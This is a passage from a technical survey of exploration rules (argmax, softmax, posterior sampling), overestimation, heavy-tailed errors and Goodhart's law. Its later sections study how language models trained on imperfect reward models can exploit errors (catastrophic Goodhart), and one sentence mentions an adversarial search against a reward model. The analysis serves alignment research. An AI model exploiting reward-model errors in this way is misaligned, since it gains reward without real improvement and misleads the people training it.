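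Jia and Ouyang (2026), in *Convergence and Regret of the Policy Gradient for Multi-Armed Bandits*, allow much larger learning rates, up to a limit proportional to the smallest gap divided by the number of actions. Their bound contains a constant that grows exponentially with the number of actions, so it doesn't necessarily conflict with Lattimore's negative result. With ten actions, gaps between 0.1 and 1, noise of standard deviation 1 and a learning rate at half the limit, the constant is above 10¹⁴. So there is good evidence that gradient-trained softmax eventually finds the best action, but much weaker evidence that it does so quickly when there are many actions.

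### Why posterior sampling keeps regret low

Posterior sampling has strong regret guarantees without needing a schedule or a learning rate. Russo and colleagues report proofs that its regret grows at the slowest possible rate in the long run when each action either succeeds or fails. For a version with normal beliefs, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues give a regret bound proportional to the sum of ln(TΔ²)/Δ over the inferior actions, where T is the number of choices and Δ is the gap between an action's mean reward and the best action's. They also give a bound proportional to √(KT × ln K) for K actions, which holds for any gaps.

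A rough calculation shows where the logarithm comes from. After N tries of an inferior action, the agent's uncertainty about it is about σ/√N. If the agent already knows the best action's value well, the chance that the inferior action gets the higher draw falls roughly like

exp(−NΔ²/(2σ²)).

This drops below 1/t once N is about 2σ² × ln(t)/Δ², and further tries are then rare. Each try adds Δ to the regret, so the total regret is about 2σ² × ln(T)/Δ. With σ = 0.5 and a gap of 0.1, this is about 69 over a million rounds. With two actions, ε-greedy at ε = 0.1 would have a regret of about 5,000.

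Posterior sampling also recovers quickly when the best action has an unlucky start. In the example with A and B, if the agent starts with a uniform prior and A fails once, the probability that A's success rate is above 0.5 is 1/4. If the agent knows that B's success rate is 0.5, it tries A with this probability in every round until it has new evidence about A. The table compares the chance of trying A in a given round when the agent has not tried it since its failure.

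| Rule | Round 10 | Round 100 | Round 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argmax | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ε-greedy, ε = 0.1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Softmax over averages, β = 4 ln t | 1% | 0.01% | 0.000001% |
| Gradient-trained softmax, η = 0.1 | 39% | 10% | 0.1% |
| Posterior sampling | 25% | 25% | 25% |

Only posterior sampling bases the chance of choosing action A on how much evidence the agent has about A. Under this rule the chance falls each time A fails, whereas under ε-greedy it stays at 5%.

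### Actions that are useful only for their information

Posterior sampling never takes an action that is certain not to be the best, even if taking it would reveal which action is. Russo and colleagues illustrate this with k ordinary actions, one of which gives a reward of 1 while the rest give 0. An extra action gives a reward of 1/(2θ), where θ is the index of the best action. This reward is at most 0.5, so the extra action is never the best, but the agent could identify the best action by taking it once.

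With 100 ordinary actions, posterior sampling tries them one at a time and makes 49.5 wrong choices on average, losing 1 each time. An agent that took the extra action first would lose less than 1 in total. Posterior sampling doesn't account for how much an action would teach the agent, just as it didn't account for the value of the second-best action in the suitcase lock example.

### Environments with traps

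Regret guarantees usually assume that the agent can recover from any mistake. Theorists call an environment ergodic if the agent can get from any situation to any other. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, examined what happens without this assumption.

An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every environment that a computer could simulate, its expected future reward eventually approaches the best achievable from its current position. In a weaker version, this need only hold on average over time. Posterior sampling over all computable environments satisfies the weaker version if the agent acts on each sampled environment for longer and longer stretches.

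The proof first shows that such an agent must try everything. Suppose it carries out some plan nine times and then never again. There is a computable environment that behaves exactly like the real one until the tenth attempt and gives the maximum reward forever afterwards. Nothing the agent has seen rules this environment out, and in it the agent would miss those rewards and break the guarantee. The agent therefore has to carry out the plan a tenth time, and by the same argument an eleventh. The argument assumes that the real environment doesn't already offer nearly maximal rewards forever, but Cohen and colleagues note that posterior sampling and the other known agents of this kind try everything even when it does.

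If one of these plans destroys the agent with probability at least ε each time, the chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a risk of one in a thousand, this bound is about 37% after 1,000 attempts and 0.005% after 10,000. The agent therefore ends up either destroyed or unable to reach its own destruction, which the paper calls incapacitated. For agents that meet only the weaker definition, the theorem does not rule out rare opportunities for destruction.

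Asymptotic optimality does not protect an agent from traps, because it compares the agent only with the best it could do from its current position. An agent caught in a trap meets the standard, since no other policy would do better there.

The theorem applies over infinite time to agents that treat every computable environment as possible. An agent with fewer hypotheses can avoid the conclusion if those hypotheses already exclude the rewards that would justify a dangerous plan. But this protection requires the designer to know which plans are dangerous. Posterior sampling also does not account for the size of a possible loss, as in the wolf example.

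An agent that weighs the expected benefit of exploring against the reward it would give up can decide to stop. Cohen and colleagues give an example in which one action always gives a reward of 0.5. Another gives 0 until some unknown round and 1 from then on, but the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that it will always give 0. If each round's reward counts for 10% less than the previous round's, trying the uncertain action once at the start is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. If the action still gives 0 in round 100, the agent becomes about 99% sure that it always will. Another try is then worth at most 0.46, so the agent stops exploring. It may miss a better reward, but stopping is reasonable given what it knows.

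One proposed agent, Mentee, lets a mentor choose its exploratory actions, and hands over control more often when it expects to learn more from doing so. In the long run, Mentee performs at least as well as the mentor, and its probability of asking for help approaches zero. In a simple simulated environment with traps, it did better than both a weak mentor and existing asymptotically optimal agents. Its exploration is only as safe as the mentor's choices.

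### When argmax explores enough

Argmax sometimes explores without added randomness, because poor results can make it switch from one action to another. This works best when there are many good actions. Suppose an agent has a thousand actions with success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, and it tries each one once. About 500 succeed, which gives them a perfect record. If the scores are plain averages, argmax takes one of these until it fails and then moves to another. It stays with an action that succeeds 60% of the time for about 2.5 tries on average, and with one that succeeds 99% of the time for about 100. The agent may abandon the best action after one failure, but it will probably find another that is nearly as good.

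A high initial estimate has a similar effect. Russo and colleagues simulated a website that shows each visitor a list of items and learns which ones attract clicks. The true attraction rates averaged about 2.4%. The table gives the total regret, in lost clicks, over 20,000 visits. UCB (upper confidence bound) is argmax with an uncertainty bonus, and the table shows its result for the best bonus size they tried.

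| Rule | 1,000 items, correct prior | 1,000 items, uniform prior | 50 items, correct prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argmax | 135 | 102 | 334 |
| UCB, best bonus | 115 | 102 | 160 |
| Posterior sampling | 72 | 82 | 183 |

With a uniform prior, the agent expects an untried item to attract half of all visitors. This estimate is far too high, but the uniform prior improved argmax's results, and UCB then did best with a bonus of zero. Russo and colleagues suggest that the wrong prior may help by making the agent optimistic about untried items. Posterior sampling still did better with either prior.

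Variety in the circumstances can also replace deliberate exploration. Suppose a doctor chooses between two drugs whose effects depend on a patient's age. If one drug looks better for young patients and the other for old ones, a doctor using argmax prescribes both and keeps learning about both. This fails if early errors make one drug look worse at every age, because the doctor then stops prescribing it. It also fails if all patients are alike, because the doctor then faces the same choice every time.

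### Language models as agents

A language model that chooses repeatedly faces the same problem. Researchers usually test it on simulated slot machines and compare it with posterior sampling and UCB. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025), for example, used games with three or five machines.

*When Greedy Wins* (2025) reports that language models often play greedily on such tasks, repeating an action that has given high rewards instead of testing the alternatives. Supervised fine-tuning on examples and reinforcement learning from the game's rewards both improved performance, and the trained models still did well in games six times as long as those in training. Reinforcement learning carried over more reliably to other kinds of slot machine. But when the researchers compared the models' choices with those of argmax and UCB, they traced much of the improvement to more sophisticated exploitation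 of known rewards. Newer models may behave differently.

A good average score is weak evidence that an agent explores enough. With success rates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, argmax eventually earns about 91% of the maximum average reward per round, even though it gets stuck on an inferior action in more than half of its runs. Counting the runs in which an agent stops trying the best action would reveal this failure.

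Variety in a model's choices is also hard to interpret. *DORA Explorer* (2026), which tested small Llama and Qwen models, points out that a language model must write out its choice as text, so its actions vary with the random sampling of tokens and are sometimes invalid. A higher temperature makes the choices more varied, but the extra variety does not necessarily favour the actions the model has the least evidence about.

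## How far softmax and posterior sampling reduce overestimation

Softmax and posterior sampling pick the top-scoring action less often than argmax does, so they might also weaken the optimizer's curse. The earlier shrinkage example, with 100 actions instead of ten, illustrates how much. The true values and the scoring noise are again independent and normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the agent chooses once. Argmax and softmax use the raw scores. Posterior sampling uses the correct posterior, which for an action with score s(a) is normal with mean s(a)/2 and variance 1/2.

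| Rule | Average number the agent acts on | Average true value of its choice |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax, β = 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.49 |
| Softmax, β = 1 | 1.89 | 0.95 |
| Softmax, β = 2 | 2.97 | 1.49 |
| Softmax, β = 4 | 3.42 | 1.71 |
| Argmax | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| Posterior sampling | 2.51 | 1.25 |

The middle column gives the chosen action's score or, for posterior sampling, its winning draw. The highest of 100 standard normal variables averages 2.51. The scores have a standard deviation of √2, so the top score averages 3.55, and that action's true value averages half as much. For softmax at β = 1, an approximation for very many actions gives a score of 2 and a true value of 1, both slightly higher than with 100 actions. In posterior sampling, each draw is a posterior mean, which has variance 1/2 across actions, plus sampling noise of the same variance. The draws therefore have a standard deviation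 of 1, so the winning draw averages 2.51, and that action's true value again averages half as much.

### Why the gain and the overestimation shrink together

Softmax at β = 1 overestimates the value of its chosen action by 0.95, compared with 1.77 for argmax. But the true value of the chosen action is also lower under softmax, at 0.95 compared with 1.77 for argmax.

This happens under any rule that chooses using only the scores and some random numbers. Given the scores, an action's expected true value is w × s(a), where w is the shrinkage weight (1/2 here) and the prior mean is 0. The random numbers carry no information about the true values, so the chosen action has an expected true value of

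Σ p(a) × w × s(a) = w × (average chosen score).

The overestimation is the remaining fraction, 1 − w, of the same average. A softer rule lowers the average chosen score, which reduces both parts by the same factor, so their ratio is the same for every value of β.

Shrinkage removes the overestimation without this loss. An agent that halves every score and then uses argmax still gets 1.77, but it gets less if it uses softmax on the halved scores.

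### When higher scores stop meaning higher value

The argument depends on r(x), the average true value of actions with score x. Here r(x) = x/2, which keeps rising as x increases. For any r that rises everywhere, argmax is the best rule for a single decision. If r levels off, a softer rule loses little by avoiding the highest scores, but it gains no true value either. Softening can raise the true value only if r falls somewhere.

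Suppose a fault in the evaluator gives one of the 100 actions a score of 5 when it is worth −3. Argmax picks this action about 98% of the time and gets −2.9 on average. Softmax at β = 1 picks it a little over a third of the time and averages about −0.5, and at β = 0.5 it averages about 0.2. An agent that knew about the fault and ignored any score of exactly 5 would average about 1.77 with argmax. Softmax helps in this example because it limits the damage from a fault that nobody has modelled. Heavy-tailed errors can have a similar effect.

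Unequally reliable scores have the same effect on a smaller scale. Restaurants A and B, from the shrinkage example, have scores of 6 and 7 but posterior means of 5.8 and 5.4. Argmax on the raw scores picks B and gets 5.4 on average. Softmax at β = 1 sometimes picks A, so it gets about 5.5. Argmax on the posterior means always picks A and gets 5.8.

### Where softmax turns into argmax

A designer who uses softmax to limit the influence of extreme scores needs to know how large β can be. Physicists solved the equivalent problem in the random energy model, which Bernard Derrida introduced to study disordered magnetic materials. The model has n configurations with independent, normally distributed energies. The system occupies each configuration with its softmax probability, where low energies correspond to high scores.

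Let S be the standard deviation of the scores and take their mean to be 0. Kistler (2014), in *Derrida's random energy models*, starts by counting. Ignoring factors that vary slowly, the expected number of scores near x standard deviations is

n × exp(−x²/2).

This falls below 1 when x exceeds √(2 ln n), so higher levels are almost always empty. Kistler also shows that the actual count at lower levels is close to its mean, by proving that its variance is small compared with the square of its mean.

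Softmax gives each action at level x a weight of exp(β × S × x). The total weight at that level is therefore about

exp(ln n − x²/2 + β × S × x),

which is largest at x = β × S. If β × S is less than √(2 ln n), many actions have scores near this level and share most of the probability. The average chosen score is then about β × S². If β × S is greater than √(2 ln n), the peak lies at a level where there are no actions. Most of the probability then goes to the few highest scores that exist, and the average chosen score stays close to the maximum. The change happens at

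β = √(2 ln n) / S.

For the 100 actions, this threshold is 2.15.

*Top Singular Value in Sum-Products of Random Matrices* (2026) restates Derrida's result for the logarithm of the average softmax weight. For n standard normal scores and an inverse temperature β = b × √(ln n), this logarithm divided by ln n approaches b²/2 when b is below √2, and √2 × b − 1 when b is above it. The logarithm's derivative with respect to β is the average chosen score, which therefore rises in proportion to β until b reaches √2 and then stops rising. A post by Malatesta describes the same pattern in the average energy.

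Beyond the threshold β_c, softmax is like argmax in that the actions it chooses all have scores near the top, but the choice itself can still vary. For very large n, two independent softmax choices from the same set of scores match with an average probability of 1 − β_c/β, so at twice the threshold they match only half the time. *Finite size corrections in the random energy model and the replica approach* (Derrida and Mottishaw, 2014) gives the formula in terms of temperature.

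The matching probability also gives the average chosen score for any number of actions. For a normal variable with mean 0 and variance S², integration by parts shows that the average of x × f(x) equals S² times the average slope of f. The slope of p(a) with respect to its own score is β × p(a) × [1 − p(a)]. Summing over the actions gives

average chosen score = β × S² × (1 − C),

where C is the average probability that two choices match. Below the threshold C is close to 0 for large n, which gives β × S². Above it, C = 1 − β_c/β gives β_c × S², or S × √(2 ln n), whatever β is.

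With 100 actions the change is gradual. C is about 0.05 at β = 1, 0.26 at β = 2 and 0.57 at β = 4. The large-n formula gives 0.46 at β = 4, and the first correction that Derrida and Mottishaw derive raises this to 0.58. Such corrections shrink only as the logarithm of n grows, so they matter even for large sets of actions. For example, the highest of a million standard normal scores averages about 4.86, whereas the leading approximation, √(2 ln n), gives 5.26.

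Under argmax, the top score and its overestimation both keep growing as the number of actions n increases. Under softmax with a fixed β, the average chosen score cannot exceed β × S², so its overestimation cannot exceed (1 − w) × β × S². By the same threshold, softmax with β = 3 and the scores above behaves much like argmax up to about exp(β² × S²/2), or 8,100, actions. Well beyond that number, the average score levels off near 6 and the true value near 3. When errors are normal, this limit reduces the true value the agent gets, but it can protect an agent whose highest scores are misleading.

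### The winning draw and expected regret

In the 100-action example, posterior sampling overestimates the value of its chosen action by 1.25. The true value averages 2.51 for the best action and 1.25 for the chosen one, so the expected regret is also 1.25. The overestimate and the expected regret are equal for any correct posterior.

Let v be the list of true values and v′ the list that the agent draws from its posterior. Let a* be the best action under v, and a′ the best under v′, which is the action the agent takes. Given the agent's data, v and v′ have the same distribution, so their maximums have the same average:

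E[v′(a′)] = E[v(a*)].

Subtracting the expected true value of the chosen action from both sides gives

E[v′(a′) − v(a′)] = E[v(a*) − v(a′)].

The left side is how much the winning draw overestimates the chosen action, and the right side is the expected regret of this choice. The proof doesn't require normal distributions or independent actions.

Russo and Van Roy (2013), in *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling*, use the same symmetry to bound regret over many rounds. Let U(a) be any number that depends only on the action and the data so far. Since a′ and a* have the same distribution given the data, U(a′) and U(a*) have the same average, and the expected regret equals

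E[U(a′) − v(a′)] + E[v(a*) − U(a*)].

They choose U(a) to be an upper confidence bound, a value that the true value is unlikely to exceed. The second term is then rarely positive, and the first is limited by how uncertain the agent still is about the action it takes. The agent never has to calculate U. For K actions with rewards between 0 and 1, they prove that the total expected regret over T rounds is at most

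2K + 4√(KT × (2 + 6 ln T)).

With 10 actions and a million rounds, this is about 0.12 per round. By the identity, the average overestimation in the winning draws has the same limit.

Posterior sampling keeps the agent from getting stuck on an inferior action, but in any given round the sampled value of the chosen action is still too high on average. This overestimation shrinks only as the agent learns.

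The posterior mean of the chosen action is a better forecast of its value than the winning draw. Its expected error is zero, because the random draw adds no information about the true values. The average gap between the winning draw and this posterior mean estimates the agent's expected regret, using only numbers the agent has, but this estimate is no more reliable than the posterior.

### A wrong prior

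If the agent's beliefs are wrong, v and v′ no longer have the same distribution, and the identity gains a term:

overestimation = expected regret + (average maximum of the draws − average maximum of the true values).

The table repeats the 100-action example for agents that are wrong about how much the true values vary. The noise in the scores still has a standard deviation of 1, and the agents know this.

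| Believed standard deviation of true values | Winning draw | True value of choice | Overestimation | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.95 | 0.38 | 1.56 |
| 1 (correct) | 2.51 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 3.62 | 1.39 | 2.23 | 1.12 |

The agent with the widest prior has the largest overestimation but the lowest regret. It gives the scores more weight relative to its random draws, so it behaves more like argmax. For a single decision, overestimation therefore does not reliably show whether a wrong prior has made the choices worse.

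When the agent makes several choices, a wrong prior also affects what it learns. Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, compare posterior sampling under a wrong prior with posterior sampling under the right one. They measure the error in the prior by total variation distance, ε, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two priors give to any event. If the true values of the actions never differ by more than B, the difference in total expected reward over H choices is at most

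2 × H² × ε × B.

One factor of H arises because the two agents can act differently at each choice, so the probability that their histories ever diverge is at most about 2Hε. The other factor arises because, after they diverge, the agent with the wrong prior can lose up to B on each of the H choices.

Simchowitz and colleagues have in mind problems such as a news site that can recommend only a few articles before a reader leaves. With 10 recommendations and B = 1, an ε of 0.001 limits the total loss to at most 0.2. An ε of 0.05 gives a bound of 10, the same as assuming the largest possible loss on every choice. They also construct priors for which the loss is about H² × ε/2 when there are far more actions than choices and ε is far below 1/H, so in general the bound cannot be improved by more than a factor of about four.

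One variant draws k hypotheses and takes the action with the highest value under any of them. Its bound is k times as large. It is more optimistic than ordinary posterior sampling, and in the worst case it is actually more sensitive to the prior.

For long runs, another bound from Russo and Van Roy is more useful. Suppose the true prior gives no set of possibilities more than c times the probability the agent's prior gives it. The agent's expected regret is then at most c times what it would be if the agent's prior were correct. This factor doesn't grow with the number of rounds, so an agent with c = 2 can still learn to choose well. But c is infinite if the agent's prior rules out something that could be true.

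Correlations between the values of actions can matter as much as their averages. Simchowitz and colleagues simulated tasks with six actions in two groups of three, where values within a group were highly correlated and the agent had 10 choices per task. One agent assumed that all six values were independent with mean 0. Two others estimated the prior from earlier tasks and soon did better, but the one that learned only the average values levelled off well below the one that also learned the correlations. After 5,000 tasks spent on exploration, the agent that learned both performed about as well as one that had the correct prior from the start.

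### An approximate posterior

An agent with the right prior may still be unable to compute the posterior exactly, as is usual with large models. *Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference* (Phan, Abbasi-Yadkori and Domke, 2019) shows that even a small error in the posterior can cause linear regret if the error persists from round to round.

In their first example, the average reward is 0.6 for action 1 and 0.5 for action 2. The prior is misleading, with a mean of 0.1 for action 1 and 0.9 for action 2, and a standard deviation of 0.5 for each. One approximation makes the posterior's standard deviations 4.5 times their correct size, and another makes them 0.3 times their correct size. Both had higher regret than exact posterior sampling over 100 rounds.

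The narrow posterior makes the agent settle on action 2. Once the agent has learned that action 2 is worth about 0.5 but has not yet tried action 1, exact sampling picks action 1 about 21% of the time, and the narrow version only about 0.4%. The wide version tries action 1 often enough to learn that it is better, but its draws vary so much that it keeps returning to action 2.

Applying the same distortions to the 100-action example shows why lock-in can't be detected from a single decision. With the wide posterior, the winning draw averages 8.17, but the chosen action is worth only 0.38. With the narrow posterior, the winning draw averages 1.85 and the chosen action is worth 1.70, nearly as much as the one argmax picks using the posterior means. Making the posterior too narrow therefore reduces overestimation and improves the immediate choice, but it also removes the exploration that posterior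 sampling is meant to provide.

Phan and colleagues measure errors with a family of divergences that includes KL divergence in both directions. Let P be the exact posterior and Q the approximation. If KL(P‖Q) may be as large as 0.1, Q can give the worse of two actions a probability of at least 9.5% in every round, even after P has become almost certain which is better. If the actions' mean rewards differ by 0.1, the expected loss in reward is at least 9,500 over a million rounds.

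A limit on KL(Q‖P) allows a different failure. Suppose P gives action 2 a 90% chance of being better, and Q leaves out every possibility in which action 1 is better. The divergence is −ln 0.9, about 0.105, and the agent takes only action 2. If the difference between the actions is independent of action 2's value under the prior, the agent learns nothing from these tries about which action is better. The 90% probability under P and the divergence therefore stay the same, and the agent never tries action 1.

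A little forced exploration fixes the second failure. In round t, the agent takes a random action with a probability, such as 1/t, that falls toward zero but sums to infinity over all rounds. Phan and colleagues prove that regret then grows more slowly than the number of rounds, even if the allowed error is a large constant. The random actions make P increasingly concentrated, and a limit on KL(Q‖P) keeps Q close to P. For example, if P gives the worse action a probability of one in a million, a divergence of 0.1 means Q can give it at most about 1.2%. Forced exploration cannot fix the first failure, because the data are already good enough in that case and the error is in the draws.

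A simulation with 50 correlated actions and 3,000 rounds tested whether adding random choices improves two approximations of posterior sampling. One approximation ignored the correlations between the actions. The other, ensemble sampling, kept five models and followed one at random in each round. Choosing a random action with probability 50/t in round t, about 255 times in total, lowered the regret of both.

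The simulations also separated errors in the draws from errors in the data. When an agent drew from the exact posterior but learned from the choices of an approximate agent, its regret was similar to the approximate agent's. When an approximate agent learned from data collected by exact posterior sampling, its regret fell considerably. The main problem in these simulations was that the approximate agents had not tried enough actions.

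## Heavy-tailed and adversarial errors

How strongly a very high score indicates a high true value depends on how common very large errors are. In the earlier 100-action example, true values and errors are both normal with standard deviation 1, so an action with score x is worth x/2 on average, however large x is. If the errors instead follow a Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, rescaled to the same standard deviation, an error above 10 has a probability of about 1 in 4,800. Under the normal distribution, an error that large would practically never occur.

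| Score | Average true value, normal errors | Average true value, t-distributed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.24 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 1.34 |
| 5 | 2.50 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 0.42 |
| 20 | 10.00 | 0.20 |

A score of 10 can come from a true value and an error of about 5 each, or from a true value near 0 and an error of about 10. With normal errors, the first explanation is much more likely. With t-distributed errors, an error of 10 is only about 15 times less likely than an error of 5, whereas a true value of 5 is about 270,000 times less likely than a true value of 0. A score of 10 is then mostly evidence of a large error.

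A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x eventually falls more slowly than exp(−t × x) for every positive t, and light-tailed otherwise. An exponential tail is the borderline case. If the errors have exponential tails on both sides and a standard deviation of 1, the average true value levels off at √2 (about 1.41) as the score rises.

### Softmax with many actions

With t-distributed errors, adding actions eventually makes argmax choose worse actions. With 100 actions, the highest score is typically about 3.7, and an action with that score is worth about 1.4 on average. With 10,000 actions, the highest score is typically about 15, and an action with that score is worth 0.28 on average. With a million, the figures are about 67 and 0.06.

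Softmax with a fixed β doesn't prevent this. Its average chosen score levels off as the number of actions, n, grows if errors are normal, but with t-distributed errors the top score and its typical lead over the second both grow roughly as the cube root of n. The top action's weight, exp(β × score), eventually exceeds the combined weight of the others, which grows only about in proportion to n until extreme scores dominate the total. At β = 1 and a million actions, the second-highest score is typically about 50 and the top score about 17 higher, so the top action is exp(17), or about 24 million, times as likely to be chosen as the next.

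With a smaller β, the same problem appears at a larger number of actions. At β = 0.1, the top action usually has a probability below 0.1% when there are a million actions, but it usually gets nearly all of the probability when there are a billion.

### Catastrophic Goodhart

Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form, where increasing the measure further does not help the true goal, from a strong form, where it harms that goal. They prove that the tail of the measure's error distribution helps determine which form occurs.

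*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines whether a KL penalty protects a language model trained on an imperfect reward, which it treats as true value plus error. Its first theorem shows that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference distribution, the model can raise its average reward by any amount while keeping its KL divergence from the reference arbitrarily close to zero.

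The proof constructs a distribution that moves a small probability, c/t, onto outcomes with rewards above t. Since those outcomes are worth at least t in reward, the average rises by about c or more. The KL cost is roughly

(c/t) × ln[(c/t) / P(reward > t)],

and under a heavy tail it shrinks to zero as t grows. Take the t-distributed errors above as the reward, with no true value in it at all. Giving rewards above 1,000 a probability of 1% raises the average by about 15, at a KL cost of about 0.17. Giving rewards above a million a probability of 0.001% also raises it by about 15, but costs only 0.0003. With normal errors of the same standard deviation, a rise of 15 costs at least 112.5.

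Kwa and colleagues extend the construction to language models, which can in principle represent any distribution over whole responses. If true value is light-tailed, a near-zero KL divergence also keeps average true value close to the reference model's. The resulting model gets an enormous average reward but is no better than before training, which they call catastrophic Goodhart. The softmax formula for the KL-regularised optimum is also undefined here, because its normalising sum is infinite for any β above zero.

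For light-tailed errors that are independent of true value, they prove that weakening the penalty makes the average true value grow without limit, provided that true value has no upper bound. The reason is visible in the formula, since

exp(β × score) = exp(β × true value) × exp(β × error).

The optimum therefore reweights true value as if there were no error. If true value is standard normal under the reference, its average under the optimum is β. The theorem as stated covers all light tails, but the argument needs tails lighter than any exponential. With the exponential-tailed errors above, no optimum exists once β reaches √2, so the average true value cannot exceed √2.

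Two further theorems apply to a simpler rule than the KL penalty, one that chooses at random among all actions whose score exceeds a threshold. As the threshold rises, the average true value falls back to its starting level if the errors are sufficiently heavy-tailed, and grows without limit if they are sufficiently light-tailed. Both theorems assume that the errors are independent of the true value.

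Dependence between error and true value can invalidate the result even when the errors are normal and average zero at every level of true value. In a counterexample from the paper, true value is standard normal, and the error has a standard deviation of 2 when true value is between −1 and 1 and is zero otherwise. Almost all very high scores come from mediocre actions with large errors. As the score threshold rises, the average true value of the actions above it approaches 1. The paper gives this limit as 0, but among these mediocre actions, those with a true value near 1 need the smallest error to reach the threshold. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) constructs a worse case where the largest errors fall on the actions with the lowest true values. Optimising the score then drives true value down to its minimum of zero, and true value falls faster when the errors have a lighter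 tail.

Training with heavy-tailed errors can cause catastrophic Goodhart, but it doesn't have to. The bad policies are one family among many that earn high rewards, and Kwa and colleagues think that ordinary training with a fixed penalty is more likely to increase both the reward and the KL divergence. They are more worried about training that holds the divergence at a target, because the model can then earn more by making rare exploits more extreme while its ordinary quality declines. A bounded reward rules out the problem but can introduce another error. For example, a stock-trading agent with clipped rewards has no incentive to keep a large loss from becoming ruinous.

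### How heavy the tails of reward models are

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, a small one based on Pythia 1.4B and the larger Starling 7B-alpha. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 short responses from Llama 7B-chat. The small model's scores looked approximately normal, as did Starling's scores for the Llama responses. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail.

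Random samples rarely reach the extremes, so the researchers also searched for high-scoring sequences with a method designed to find adversarial prompts. The best one scored only about 1.9 points above the average Llama response, and Llama was extraordinarily unlikely to produce it. Using it 1% of the time would raise the average reward by about 0.02 at a KL divergence of 13.35, which is far less reward per unit of divergence than in the heavy-tailed example.

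These results are consistent with light tails, but they cover only two models, and the search reached a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. They also describe the reward itself, so they are only indirect evidence about its error. Gao, Schulman and Hilton had earlier found that true quality eventually declines when a model optimises a small reward model too hard. If the errors are light-tailed, a likely explanation for this decline, and the one Kwa and colleagues favour, is that error and true value are dependent.

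Later work has not overturned this picture. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, report that open reward models often look light-tailed on prompts like those in their training data. To study heavy tails they had to create them, by distorting rewards or by attacking the reward model with chosen tokens. They replace the KL penalty with one based on Rényi divergence, which at order 2 is

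D₂ = ln Σ p(a)²/π₀(a).

Squaring the probability makes D₂ large when even a little probability moves onto very rare outcomes. In the two constructions above, the KL divergence is only 0.17 and 0.0003, but D₂ is about 13 and 20. For rewards with a standard deviation of 1, a D₂ limit of 0.17 allows the average to rise by at most 0.43. Zhang and colleagues prove finite limits for a broad class of heavy tails, and in their experiments higher-order Rényi penalties kept the trained reward closer to a "gold" reward that stood in for true value. These limits restrict how far a model can exploit errors but do not guarantee that the model improves.

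*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) estimates tails separately for each prompt, but uses "heavy-tailed" differently. Its rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a heavy tail means that many responses score close to 1. The method selects more cautiously in that case and more greedily when high scores are rare. It improved performance on several benchmarks, but those results provide little evidence about unbounded errors.

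### Softmax against an adversary

Softmax does offer a precise kind of protection. Suppose that an adversary sees the agent's choice probabilities, but not the action it will draw, and then chooses the error in each score. An error of e(a) lowers the action's true value to s(a) − e(a), and a negative error raises it. The adversary has to stay within the budget

Σ π₀(a) × exp(β × e(a)) ≤ 1,

where π₀ is the reference distribution. It can therefore make some actions worse only by making others better.

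The most damaging errors maximise Σ p(a) e(a) within this budget. Using a multiplier gives

e(a) = (1/β) × ln[p(a)/π₀(a)],

so the adversary lowers the value of actions that the agent favours more than the reference does. The agent's average true value is then Σ p(a) s(a) − (1/β) × KL(p‖π₀). This is the quantity that softmax maximises, so no other rule guarantees more. Ortega and Lee (2014), in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, derived this result for single decisions.

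Suppose two actions score 1 and 0, with β = 1 and a uniform reference.

| Rule | Probability of the first action | Average score | Guaranteed true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Argmax | 1 | 1 | 0.31 |
| Uniform choice | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Against softmax, the worst alteration lowers the first action's value by 0.38 and raises the second's by 0.62. Both values are then 0.62, so the agent could not gain by changing its probabilities. Against argmax, the adversary can lower the first action's value by nearly ln 2, or 0.69, because it can offset this by greatly raising the value of the unused second action.

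The guarantee holds even when the errors depend on the scores or on true values, but only if they fit the budget, and heavy-tailed errors may not. With a million actions, a uniform reference and β = 1, no error that fits the budget can exceed ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8, while the largest of a million t-distributed errors is typically about 67. Errors that exceed the budget reduce the guaranteed value by (1/β) × ln Σ π₀(a) exp(β × e(a)). At β = 1, this reduction is about 0.5 for a very large number of normal errors with standard deviation 1. For heavy-tailed errors, it grows without limit as the number of actions increases.

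Brekelmans and colleagues extend the analysis to sequences of actions and to other penalties. They show that a higher β shrinks the set of reward alterations that the agent's guarantee covers. In one grid world, an agent earns 5 points for reaching a pill and loses 1 for stepping in water. When the agent is next to the pill, the worst alteration lowers the reward for stepping toward it and raises the reward for steps toward the water.

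In *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021) prove a related result for a general class of penalties and test entropy bonuses in two simulated control tasks. They trained agents with soft actor-critic on altered rewards and measured performance on the true ones. In Pendulum, where the agent swings a pole upright, they added about 5 points to every reward of −5 or lower, which made poor positions look better. In HalfCheetah, a running task, they added about 3 points to every reward of zero or below. In both tasks, some entropy worked better than none, but too much hurt performance. The experiment shows that entropy can help when the reward is wrong, but it does not test the guarantee, because the alterations were fixed in advance rather than chosen as the worst the budget allowed.

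### Quantilizers

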